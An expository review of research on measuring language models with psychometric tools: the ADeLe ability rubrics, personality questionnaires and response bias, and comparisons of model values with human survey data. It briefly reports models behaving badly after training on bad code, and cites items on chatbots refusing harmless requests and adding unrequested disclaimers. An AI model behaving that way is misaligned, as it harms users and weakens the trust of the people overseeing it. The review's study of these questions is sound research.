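The scale of such an index depends on which models and benchmarks are in its data. The ADeLe Team objects that both change every few months, so the scale changes with them. The team's own method, ADeLe, rates the questions instead. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026.

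The method has 18 rubrics, each describing how much of one thing a question demands, from 0 for none to 5 or more for a very high level. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A question about where a character will look for a marble that someone moved without her knowing might get a 4 for understanding minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

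They then gave the questions to 15 models. To measure a model's ability on one rubric, they selected the questions at each level that made no higher demand on any other rubric, and calculated the share the model got right. They fitted a falling curve to these success rates and took the model's ability to be the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability score of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% of the relevant questions right. If someone added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, its accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability score would stay the same because its success rate at each difficulty level wouldn't change. Adding another model to the study wouldn't change the score either. Scores are less reliable for the strongest models, which still answer many of the hardest questions correctly. Their success curves cross 50% above level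 5, where there are no ratings, and where they cross depends partly on an artificial point that the researchers added at level 20 with a success rate of zero.

Ratings of this kind can help settle arguments about whether models can reason. According to the ADeLe Team, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another because the second is much more demanding. Ratings can also show when a test measures something other than its label suggests. The team compared what 14 benchmarks are meant to measure with what their questions require, and gave nine, including the SAT and the LSAT, a validity score of 0%. This standard is harsh for an exam that law schools use to choose between applicants, but the score is a reasonable warning against reading a model's LSAT result as a measure of logic.

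### How well do the ratings predict success?

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model, which used a question's ratings to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly. They compared these predictors with one based on the words in the question and with a small Llama model trained to make the same forecasts. The scores below give the chance that a predictor ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect sorting scores 1.

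| Questions to predict | ADeLe ratings | Trained Llama model | Words in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from unseen tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from unseen benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

In the 2025 preprint, the ratings predict no better than the trained Llama model on familiar tasks, but they hold up better on unfamiliar material, where testers most need them. Predictions are worse for models trained to reason step by step. For OpenAI's o1, the prediction score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unseen benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to make such models fail. The models of late 2026 are far stronger than o1, so the shortage would now be worse.

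A Microsoft article on the work by the ADeLe Team reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. This seems to be a misreading of the 0.88 and 0.87 in the preprint, which come from familiar tasks and measure the chance of putting two questions in the right order, not the share of questions judged correctly. The scores on unseen tasks are 0.85 and 0.84, which are still good results.

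The predictors were also trained on thousands of each model's own answers, so their accuracy doesn't show that someone could forecast a result equally well just by comparing the model's profile of 18 abilities with a new task.

### Do the rubrics escape human calibration?

ADeLe needs no human sample to score a model, but its scale is based on estimates of how many people can answer a question. For the knowledge rubrics, Zhou and colleagues modeled the levels roughly on primary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. From education statistics, they estimated that about one person in 10^(l − 1) can answer a question at level l, and they extended this rule to all the rubrics. Under this rule, about one person in 100 can answer a level-3 question, and about one in 10,000 can answer a level-5 question. If the rule is true, levels are comparable across rubrics,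 but nobody has checked it by giving the questions to a large sample of people.

So the scale is defined by differences between people, but it lacks the human data that a psychologist would normally require. It is also unclear why questions that fewer people can answer should be harder for a model, given how weakly human and model difficulty agreed on school and medical exams. Yet models do fail more often as the ratings rise. One likely reason is that the questions, like METR's tasks, range from trivial to graduate-level.

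Another possible reason is that the rater is a language model, which might rate a question as demanding because it is hard for language models. GPT-4o was both the rater and the most predictable of the 15 models, but this is only weak evidence of circularity, because it was also the most predictable under the two methods that didn't use its ratings. Five of the researchers also rated 900 questions, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the ones they gave after discussing their disagreements. This agreement would be more reassuring if the human raters had not worked on the project.

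Different language models can also rate the same question differently. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, wrote 18 new rubrics and had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash apply them. On two rubrics, one for attention and self-control and one for remembering to do things later, the two models' ratings correlated below 0.1, and the researchers dropped both rubrics. On the other 16, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. The researchers answer the charge of circularity by pointing out that the rater only classifies questions, using criteria that human experts wrote. This answer is fair but limited, because at a correlation of 0.38 the choice of rater could still change a model's profile.

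The categories come mostly from psychology too, though Zhou and colleagues left out some that they think are uninformative about machines, such as working memory and processing speed. Such a list has no obvious category for weaknesses that people don't have. For example, a rater using a rubric for quantitative reasoning would rate counting to 83 and counting to 100 the same, and so miss GPT-4's trouble with uncommon numbers. The rubric for unusual questions might reveal this weakness, but only if the rater knew which numbers are unusual for a model.

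Good predictions don't show that the categories are the right ones. Zhou and colleagues report that six of the rubrics predict almost as well as all 18, and the ADeLe Team says that the initial choice of categories matters little once a predictor has learned from real results. That helps forecasting, but if many lists work about equally well, the success of the 18-rubric list is only weak evidence that models have a separate ability for each rubric.

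### Profiles built on lists of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song and others, stays closer to human testing. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with the breadth of ability of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, tests each one with the kinds of tasks psychologists give people, and combines the results into a score from 0% to 100%.

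Used as a checklist, this only has to assume that the theory covers most of what an educated adult can do. Reading the results as measurements of separate abilities requires a much stronger assumption, that a model's abilities divide up as human ones do. Ilić and Gignac could not fit the groups they expected from the same theory, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection also applies to the single percentage, because the percentage depends on how much each ability counts.

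Google DeepMind published a cognitive framework for measuring progress towards AGI in March 2026. The ADeLe Team considers it similar to *A Definition of AGI* but better grounded, with a different theoretical list of abilities. The framework too fixes its categories before examining how models' abilities group together. The team mainly objects that neither proposal rates tasks on general scales, so neither can predict much about a new task. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has another set of scales, on which experts assign each system a level without deriving it from test results.

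Prunty and colleagues assume less about how abilities group, although their list also comes from psychology. They point out that employers compare applicants on what differs between adults, such as training and experience, and can ignore abilities that nearly all adults share, such as knowing that an object still exists when it is out of sight. An AI system may lack one of these shared abilities, so the list includes them. The researchers merged rubrics when the same questions rated highly on them, which reduced the remaining 16 to eight. The merging reflects which demands occur together in existing benchmarks, and those demands could involve quite separate abilities in a person or a model.

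They profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-nano, on 19,535 questions. The systems differed in overall level but had similar strengths and weaknesses. They were strong in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weak in reasoning about objects and tools. They were generally weak in planning too, though Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than the others.

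Prunty and colleagues say that level 4 on one rubric need not be as demanding as level 4 on another, so it is hard to say that a system is better at language than at planning. The high estimates are also above the levels that the questions tested. Only 3% of the questions reached level 3 for language and none went higher, but the average estimate for language was above 4. The estimates for objects and tools were the hardest to separate from those for other abilities.

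The study also shows that its method needs a group of systems to estimate how able each one is overall. In simulations with 20 artificial systems whose true abilities the researchers knew, the method recovered each system's strengths and weaknesses well. But when it analysed each system separately, its estimates of their overall levels had a correlation of only 0.12 with the true ones. The correlation rose to 0.98 when the systems shared one baseline.

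The study asked 410 employees only to judge what their work requires, by dividing 100 points among the abilities that mattered most for each of their main activities. The researchers then used the answers to weight the systems' profiles. No employee answered the benchmark questions, and Zhou and colleagues profiled no people either. Prunty and colleagues suggest that people could answer a selection of the rated questions. This would put people and AI systems on the same scale and test whether the levels are as rare among people as the rubrics imply. Until then, suitability scores can be used to find the system that fits a job best, but not to tell whether it would do the job as well as the person who has it now.

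## Do personality and risk questionnaires measure traits in language models?

Because a personality questionnaire has no right answers, a model's scores are informative only if its answers reflect a trait. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence that they can. Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, including Cambridge, gave personality questionnaires to 18 models and concluded that the measurements are reliable and valid for some models under some prompts. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in December 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

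### One model, 1,250 respondents

Calculating a correlation requires more than one set of answers, so Serapio-García and colleagues created 1,250 simulated respondents from each model by combining 50 short biographies, five ways of introducing an item and five versions of the answer scale. The model had to answer as the person in the biography, for example someone who loves mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter. It received each item in a separate prompt, so its earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

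The main questionnaire was the IPIP-NEO, which has 300 items on the Big Five traits. The researchers also used the 44-item Big Five Inventory and 11 scales for related qualities, such as aggression and creativity. One of their measures of reliability was Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The minimum required alpha was 0.70, which a long test reaches easily. The IPIP-NEO has 60 items for each trait, so an average correlation of only 0.1 between items gives an alpha of 0.87.

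They also checked validity. A model's extraversion scores on the two questionnaires should correlate strongly, and this correlation should exceed those between different traits by at least 0.40.

| Model | Alpha across the five traits | Same trait, two questionnaires | Lead over different traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (no instruction tuning) | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.75 to 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
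| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.51 |

Models without instruction tuning failed these checks at every size. Larger instruction-tuned models mostly did well, and their scores correlated with the other scales much as human scores do. For example, the more agreeable characters reported less aggression.

But only five of the 18 models reached the required lead of 0.40. Even in GPT-4o, the correlations between different traits averaged about 0.42 in size, so the five traits overlapped a good deal. The two questionnaires may also agree partly because the models had seen them before. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports, from tests on 21 models, that models had memorised items from the 44-item inventory and could adjust their answers to reach a target score.

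### Giving a model a personality

Serapio-García and colleagues then told the models which personality to have. They used 104 adjectives, such as "talkative" and "silent", with qualifiers such as "a bit" or "extremely", to set each trait at one of nine levels. In 11 of the 12 models they tested this way, the requested levels had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80 with the questionnaire scores. In Flan-PaLM 540B, moving a trait from the lowest level to the highest raised the typical score by 3.67 points out of a possible 4. Setting all five traits at once was harder, but each trait still moved by at least 2.5 points on average in the best models.

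The instructions also changed what the models wrote. Four models wrote social media posts under the same prompts, and the researchers scored the posts with software that estimates personality from text. When they asked Flan-PaLM 540B for extremely high neuroticism, its posts were full of words like "hate", "depressed" and "nervous". When they asked for extremely low neuroticism, it wrote about being happy and relaxed. Across the four models, the average correlation between questionnaire scores and post scores was 0.67, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

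This doesn't mean that questionnaires reveal more about models than about people. The same instruction produced both the questionnaire answers and the posts, so a prompt that asks for an extremely anxious character will raise neuroticism in both. The researchers also spread the characters evenly from one extreme to the other, whereas most people are near the middle, and a wider spread produces higher correlations. The experiment shows that a developer can give a capable model a character and use a questionnaire to check that the instruction worked, but not what personality the model has without the instruction or how it will behave in other kinds of task. Serapio-García warns, in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and then act aggressively.

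### Forward and reverse items

Meyer and colleagues studied how models differ when nobody gives them a character to play. They treated each of 56 instruction-tuned models as one respondent. Forty-six were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The other ten were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI, tested in April and May 2026.

The models answered the 300-item personality questionnaire that Serapio-García and colleagues had used, plus 24 measures of risk-taking, including questionnaires and gambling tasks. The personality questionnaire counts as five instruments, one per trait, which makes 29 in all. For comparison, the researchers had personality answers from 20,993 people and risk answers from 1,507.

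On a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed, because agreeing indicates more of the trait, and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed, because agreeing indicates less. An anxious person tends to agree with the first and disagree with the second, while a respondent biased towards high numbers tends to agree with both.

This makes it possible to separate the trait from the bias. Let F be a respondent's average answer to the forward items, R the average answer to the reverse items, and m the midpoint of the scale. In Meyer and colleagues' model, leaving out noise,

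F = trait + bias

R = 2m − trait + bias

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait. This gives two estimates:

trait = m + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − m

On a scale from 1 to 5, where the midpoint is 3, two respondents might look like this:

| | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 4.2 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0 |
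| Respondent B | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 1 |

A test with only forward items would give both respondents 4.2, even though A's answers depend on what the items are about and B mostly picks high numbers.

The same reasoning applies to gambles. If the risky option is labelled A in some problems and B in others, someone who likes risk will choose the risky option under either label, while someone biased towards B will keep choosing B.

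### What separates one model from another

If people differ mainly in the trait, those with high averages on forward items should have low averages on reverse items. Meyer and colleagues found this pattern in people, with correlations between the two averages ranging from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five personality traits. In models the correlations were positive, from +0.61 to +0.81, so a model that gave higher answers to "I worry about things" also tended to give higher answers to "I keep my cool".

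The correlation can be converted into the share of variation that comes from bias:

share due to bias = (1 + correlation) / 2

For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, so bias accounted for 9% of the variation between people and 84% of the variation between models. Across all five traits, bias's share ranged from 9% to 16% in people and from 81% to 90% in models. The formula leaves out noise, so the rest of the variation is the trait's share.

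Five models gave the same number to every item, but the correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74 without them. Trouble with negation doesn't explain the result either, because leaving out reverse items that contain a negation changed the correlations by at most 0.08.

Larger open models had slightly less bias, but the correlation with size was weak (−0.14 to −0.25) and not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about double on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues consider ten models too few for firm conclusions, and developers have since released newer ones.

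It is unclear what causes the bias. Training on human feedback might teach models to agree with whatever users say, and *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* found a tendency to agree in all three models it covered. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, this was equivalent to a bias of about 0.75 on the scale used here, and for GPT-4 about 0.3, while the average for a million people was close to zero. But in Meyer and colleagues' larger sample, some models favoured high numbers and others low ones, which a general habit of agreeing wouldn't produce. Each model's bias was also fairly stable, especially within the same kind of test, so a preference for high numbers is a lasting property of some models, but it isn't a personality trait such as neuroticism.

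### Reliability that comes from bias

Response bias can make a test look very reliable. Suppose that bias alone makes the answers to 20 items correlate at 0.6 with one another. If all 20 items are forward-keyed, Cronbach's alpha is 0.97, and a researcher would probably conclude that the test measures something real. If ten are reverse-keyed, the scoring reverses the answers to those ten, so 100 of the 190 pairs of items correlate at −0.6. The average correlation falls to about −0.03, and alpha becomes negative.

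Meyer and colleagues introduced the term response orthogonality for the proportion of items on which the trait and the bias push answers in opposite directions. It ranges from zero, when all items are keyed the same way, to one half, when the instrument is fully balanced. Across the 29 instruments, it correlated with the average agreement between items at −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. Models' alphas ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items. On balanced instruments, the agreement between models' answers to different items fell to about zero, and some alphas were negative. People's answers to different items still agreed, as they should if they reflect a trait.

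The researchers presented the items in ten ways, including with the answer options in reverse order, and the pattern held in all of them. It also held for the gambling tasks, so replacing questions with choices doesn't avoid the problem.

Serapio-García and colleagues had already reported negative alphas. One would expect an alpha like PaLM 62B's −0.55 from a model that responds more to the format of the items than to their content.

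### Choosing the items and getting the profile

Whoever picks the items can change the profile of a respondent with a strong bias. In the table above, A scores 4.2 for the trait on both the forward items and the reverse items, after the usual scoring subtracts each reverse answer from 6. B scores 4.2 on the forward items but only 2.2 on the reverse items. If the trait were extraversion, a researcher could make B look outgoing by using only the forward items, or shy by using only the reverse items.

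Meyer and colleagues compared each model's profile based only on forward-keyed items with its profile based only on reverse-keyed items, using the 14 instruments with enough items of both kinds. Their measure of instability averaged 0.48 for open models and 0.23 for proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 for the average person. The profiles of even the leading Claude and GPT-5.4 models changed substantially. Risk profiles were less stable than personality profiles, possibly because training data contain more about personality tests than about risk tests.

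However, the 0.09 figure makes people look more consistent than they are, because it is an average over many respondents. Averaging removes noise, but it also cancels out the biases of people who favour opposite ends of the scale. It is fairer to compare the models with individual people, and the proprietary models came close to the human median on some traits. One of the gambling tasks is also hard to interpret because its forward and reverse problems differed in whether the gambles involved gains or losses. People often take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and a model with the same preference would seem to have a response bias.

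### Do the five traits appear at all?

Other researchers have asked whether models' answers form the same five groups as people's. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) first examined whether the items in five Big Five questionnaires suit language models. An item such as "I am the life of the party" makes little sense for a model, which can't attend parties. They found that the original items were unsuitable, but that adapted versions could be suitable. They then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families.

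Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores. Four of the five traits also correlated with one another at 0.92 or more, so a model's score on one almost determined its score on the others. The Big Five are only weakly related in people, so better wording didn't reproduce the human pattern.

The 3% shouldn't be compared with Meyer and colleagues' 81% to 90%, because the first describes how little models differed and the second describes what the differences consist of. The near-identical traits could have more than one cause. A bias towards high numbers raises scores on every trait that the test measures mainly with forward items. Zierahn and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning and found that it moved scores towards socially desirable traits. If tuning raises several desirable scores at once, those scores will rise together across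 a sample that includes models with and without it.

Earlier studies reached similar conclusions with less suitable samples. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared 365 people with about 400 runs of each of three GPT models. On a questionnaire about six personality traits, the expected structure fitted the human answers only moderately well. Fitting it to GPT-3.5's answers produced correlations above 1, which are impossible, and the calculation for GPT-4 never reached a solution. GPT-4 Turbo answered some items the same way in every run, so the researchers left it out. On a second questionnaire, about traits such as sadism and psychopathy, the GPT answers had too little in common for a factor analysis. Since each GPT sample came from repeated runs of one model, these failures are weak evidence about differences between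 models.

Münker's *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* found that none of six models reproduced the four humour styles that a questionnaire distinguishes in people.

A language model's answers to a personality test can be highly reliable without fitting the structure the test is meant to have. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Llama 2 answered as 100 different characters. Its average alpha, which measures how consistently the items on a scale are answered, was 0.94, compared with 0.87 for people. But a statistical model with one factor per trait fitted Llama 2's answers much worse than people's, with scores of 0.49 for Llama 2 and 0.79 for people on an index where 1 is a perfect fit.

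Serapio-García and colleagues did not rely on factor analysis because they had reused the same 50 biographies in many combinations. When they tried it as an exploration, at least 72% of the items grouped under the expected trait in Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, but fewer than 45% did in Mixtral and the smallest Llama 2 chat model. Capable models can apparently imitate much of the trait structure found in people when they play human characters.

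### Characters within a model and differences between models

Using the same 300-item questionnaire, Serapio-García and colleagues found that it measured personality reliably, while Meyer and colleagues found mostly bias. These findings may not conflict, because the first team varied the character assigned to a single model, while the second compared different models with no assigned character.

Response bias cannot explain the high reliability of GPT-4o's answers when it played characters. Between 40% and 60% of the questionnaire's items for each trait are reverse-keyed, and with that balance, bias alone would produce an alpha near or below zero. GPT-4o's alphas were 0.95 to 0.97, so the way its answers changed from one character to another must have depended on the items' content. The overlap between traits suggests that some of this reliability came from biographies that made a character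 seem better or worse in general, but even that effect required the model to respond to content.

Playing characters consistently doesn't show that a model has a personality of its own. A personality test could reliably distinguish the roles an actor plays without revealing anything about the actor. A model's ability to play roles is still worth measuring, for example if researchers want to use the model to simulate survey respondents.

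Each side draws some conclusions that its design can't support. The published abstract of *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* refers to traits "embedded in these models", but the experiments mainly measured traits that prompts had introduced. Meyer and colleagues call models' profiles artefacts of the instrument and say that earlier reliability figures need to be re-examined. Their results justify this for comparisons between models in their default state, and for any test with few reverse-keyed items. They don't show that the same questionnaire fails to measure a character described in the prompt.

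They defend their choice by arguing that a model's default behaviour matters most in use. This is reasonable for a general chatbot, but many companies give their chatbots a name and a manner. To connect the two kinds of evidence, researchers could have 50 models each play the same 50 characters, then calculate how much of the variation comes from the character, from the model, and from how each model plays each character.

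### When every respondent has the same trait

Even if models barely differ in a trait, each of them could have it. Suppose three respondents are equally agreeable and differ only in how they use the scale:

| | Trait | Bias | Forward mean | Reverse mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent 1 | 4 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Respondent 2 | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Respondent 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

The forward and reverse averages correlate at +1, so the formula attributes 100% of the variation to bias. But all three respondents are more agreeable than the midpoint, as the trait estimate correctly shows. Correlations can't detect a trait that every respondent has, just as they can't detect shared abilities in factor analysis.

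AI developers have a reason to produce a trait of this kind, because they all want helpful and pleasant assistants. In *LLMs Aren't Human* (2026), Zierahn and colleagues review earlier studies and find that models generally score high on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism. The models that Meyer and colleagues tested, however, scored near the midpoint on all five traits. These models could have moderate traits, or they could have failed to respond to the content of the items. Half of the open models in the study had no more than 7.5 billion parameters, which may partly explain the different result.

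To show that one model has a stable trait, researchers would need to test it repeatedly, with different items, wordings and situations, and get similar results. The evidence so far is mostly unfavourable. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) reports large shifts in the scores of 25 open models, including very large ones, based on more than two million responses.

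In their review, Zierahn and colleagues consider six characteristics of a personality trait, including stability over time, consistency across situations and an influence on behaviour, and conclude that language models don't fully meet any of them. But the studies they cite on stability over time disagree and often lack the usual statistics. The review gives reason to doubt claims about a model's personality, but it doesn't prove that the model has no stable traits.

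### Differences that aren't human traits

Models may differ in consistent ways that don't match the traits named in human questionnaires. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models. A single component explained 47.1% of the variation in questionnaire scores. Models that scored high on it agreed more with statements about feelings, bodily sensations and other inner experiences, and less with socially desirable statements. Models from the same company could score far apart on it, with GPT-5.4 at 1.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro at −10.3.

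When the researchers asked the models to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed less about items on topics such as mental imagery and inner speech. This suggests that the models differ partly in what they will claim about themselves, rather than in what they can say about people. But a habit of choosing high or low numbers can also produce a component shared by many questionnaires. Human ratings of the items' content explained only 22% of the variation in how closely items followed the shared component.

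*The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) builds on this study and attributes models' self-descriptions to two effects of training: it teaches models to describe themselves as warm and thoughtful, and it discourages them from admitting to distress, flaws or risky ambitions. Models can still readily express such things when they answer as a simulated person. If this is right, a model's answers about itself and its answers in character result partly from different training pressures, so neither can substitute for the other.

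A questionnaire written for language models may do better than one written for people. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. He gave them to 25 models 30 times each and found five factors that replicated, each with an alpha of at least 0.93. Given Meyer and colleagues' results, an alpha that high is reassuring only if enough of the items are reverse-keyed.

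The best evidence that models have individual dispositions comes from a study that used no personality questions. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, concrete or morally good each word is. Wulff is also one of the researchers behind the study of 56 models, and the method again separates bias from content:

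rating = overall average + word effect + model bias + model's own view of the word + noise

Suppose that models rate "thunder" at 6 for excitement on average, and that one model's ratings are half a point higher than the others' across all words. We would expect that model to rate "thunder" at 6.5, so a rating of 8 is 1.5 points higher than expected. If this difference persists over repeated ratings, it reflects that model's particular response to the word.

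These individual views accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34% for how masculine or feminine it seems. Each model's deviations on one scale were also easier to predict from its own deviations on the other scales than from other models' deviations. The differences between these models therefore can't be entirely due to bias or noise, even though personality tests mostly pick up bias. But the models rated each word on its own, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences would persist in a fuller context or affect anything else the models do.

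## Do AI values and preferences vary as human ones do?

Surveys of values ask people what matters to them, such as tradition, security or personal freedom. Like personality questionnaires, they are informative because people answer them differently. Researchers can also compare AI systems' answers with those of very large human samples.

AI systems' values and preferences could vary less than people's, have a different average, or vary along dimensions that people's don't. Any of these can be true without the others. Suppose that people's support for tradition ranges from 0 to 10 and averages 5. Ten models that all score between 7 and 8 vary less than people and have a different average. If the models also disagree strongly about something on which nearly all people agree, they vary along a dimension that a survey written for people would probably leave out.

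### The space of possible minds and the human text

Yudkowsky, who argued that people occupy a narrow band of intelligence, also argues in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, on the website Read the Sequences, that humanity is a tiny dot in a vast space of possible minds. People share one brain architecture, and members of a species that reproduces sexually can't differ too much. AI systems have no such common origin, so two of them might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. He therefore warns against claims about what all minds do. A claim about every mind that a trillion bits could specify has 2 to the power of a trillion chances to be false. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* makes the same argument with a billion yes-or-no design choices.

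But the number of possible minds doesn't determine which ones developers will build. Nearly all possible 300-page strings of letters are gibberish, yet most books in a library are readable, because people wrote them. Developers build today's leading models from similar neural networks, train them on overlapping text from the internet, and then train them further to be helpful assistants. The models could easily end up similar to one another. Yudkowsky's argument is still a good reason not to assume that a finding about these models will hold for systems built differently.

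The opposite expectation, that AI values will resemble human ones, rests on models' training on human writing. Carlsmith, a philosopher who has since joined Anthropic, points out that a model trained this way has to learn early on what people mean by honesty or helpfulness. Later training can turn these concepts into motives. Evolution, by contrast, couldn't make people aim directly at spreading their genes, because until recently nobody had the concept. Work on model personas gives this expectation some support. After training on bad code, some models began to behave badly on unrelated subjects, as if they had taken on the character of someone who would write such code.

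However, a model can understand honesty without caring about it, as a good con artist does. Human text also describes cruelty and deceit, and later training could build on those, or on something that has no human name. Carlsmith himself finds it quite plausible that current systems' motives would look strange if we really understood them. He also thinks pessimists use the evidence selectively, since they treat a chatbot's outbursts as a sign that alignment is hard but don't treat their rarity as a sign that it is easy.

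Neither expectation requires models to vary as widely as people, because similar training could make their values and preferences cluster tightly. The two expectations differ on where that cluster should lie and on whether the differences within it should resemble the differences among people.

### Everyday questions in five countries

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 models with 15,000 people from representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday chatbot requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and picked the best of four answers to each. Two answers leaned towards opposite ends of a value dimension, a third was balanced, and the fourth was a model's default answer, which the main analysis leaves out.

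The comparison uses two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. Choices at the traditional or survival end scored 0, those in the middle scored 0.5 and those at the secular or self-expression end scored 1. The models wrote their own answers to the same requests, and GPT-4o judged which way each answer leaned.

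In every country, people's scores covered all four combinations of values. When the models answered in English, nearly all their scores were secular and self-expressive. This supports two of the three claims, because the models varied less than people and their average differed from the human average.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues report that the models' English answers match only 41% of human preferences. They counted a person as matched if the person scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions. This rule has no upper limit, so even people more secular than any model count as matched. It is therefore safer to read the 41% as the share of people who lean the same way as the models than as the share who would like the models' answers.

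The study probably exaggerates how much more people vary than models. Each person saw 20 requests, about 14 of which concerned these two dimensions, so a person's score on each dimension comes from about seven choices. If people picked at random among the three coded answers, their scores would have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. For models, the figure would be about 0.09, because they answered all the requests. Some of the variation among people is therefore due to chance, but chance can't explain why the models cluster in one corner instead of around the human average.

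The cluster also depends on the language and the request. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models leaned the same way but less strongly, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values. When models wrote four separate answers in English, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% a survival one. Asking for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. So the models can express a wider range of human values than they do by default, as we would expect if they had learned these values from human text.

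The narrowness may also sustain itself. Developers often train models on people's choices between several model-written answers. If none of the answers expresses traditional values, the choices can't show that anyone wanted one that did.

### One model compared with a country

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a larger human sample of about 95,000 people who answered the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022. The researchers gave each of 106 models 150,000 queries across 625 scenarios, which varied factors such as economic conditions and social pressure. They then scored the answers of people and models on ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including power, security, tradition and stimulation.

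The study compared how much each model's repeated answers varied with how much answers varied among people in each country. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less than any national group, even though the scenarios were designed to shift their answers. This measures variation within each model, so it doesn't show that models differ little from one another. It is still a good reason not to use one model to represent a population.

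Most of the distance between models and people came from a shifted average. On a single scale, the researchers' measure of distance works out as

distance² = (difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

and the averages accounted for about 92% of the squared distance. Suppose that a model's average is 0.7 away from people's, and that the standard deviation is 0.3 for people and 0.1 for the model. The squared distance is 0.49 + 0.04 = 0.53, of which the averages account for 92%. Yet the model varies only a third as much as people do. The 92% therefore shows that the averages are far apart, but not that the difference in spread is small.

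It is less clear whether the models lie outside the human range. Zhang, Chen and colleagues write in some passages that the models are at "the edge" of human values and in others that they are entirely outside them. They sort people into five types, one of which most leading models resemble. They describe that type as outside the natural range of human values, although 10.5% of the survey's respondents belong to it. Part of their evidence is a map that reduces the ten values to two dimensions using a method called UMAP. UMAP is designed to keep similar points together but can distort the distances between groups, so models that form a separate group on the map may not be separate in the original ten dimensions.

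Distances in all ten dimensions are more informative:

| | Distance from the human average |
|---|---|
| Hunyuan 7B | 0.41 |
| Human baseline (average distance between people) | 0.53 |
| Doubao 1.5 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 |

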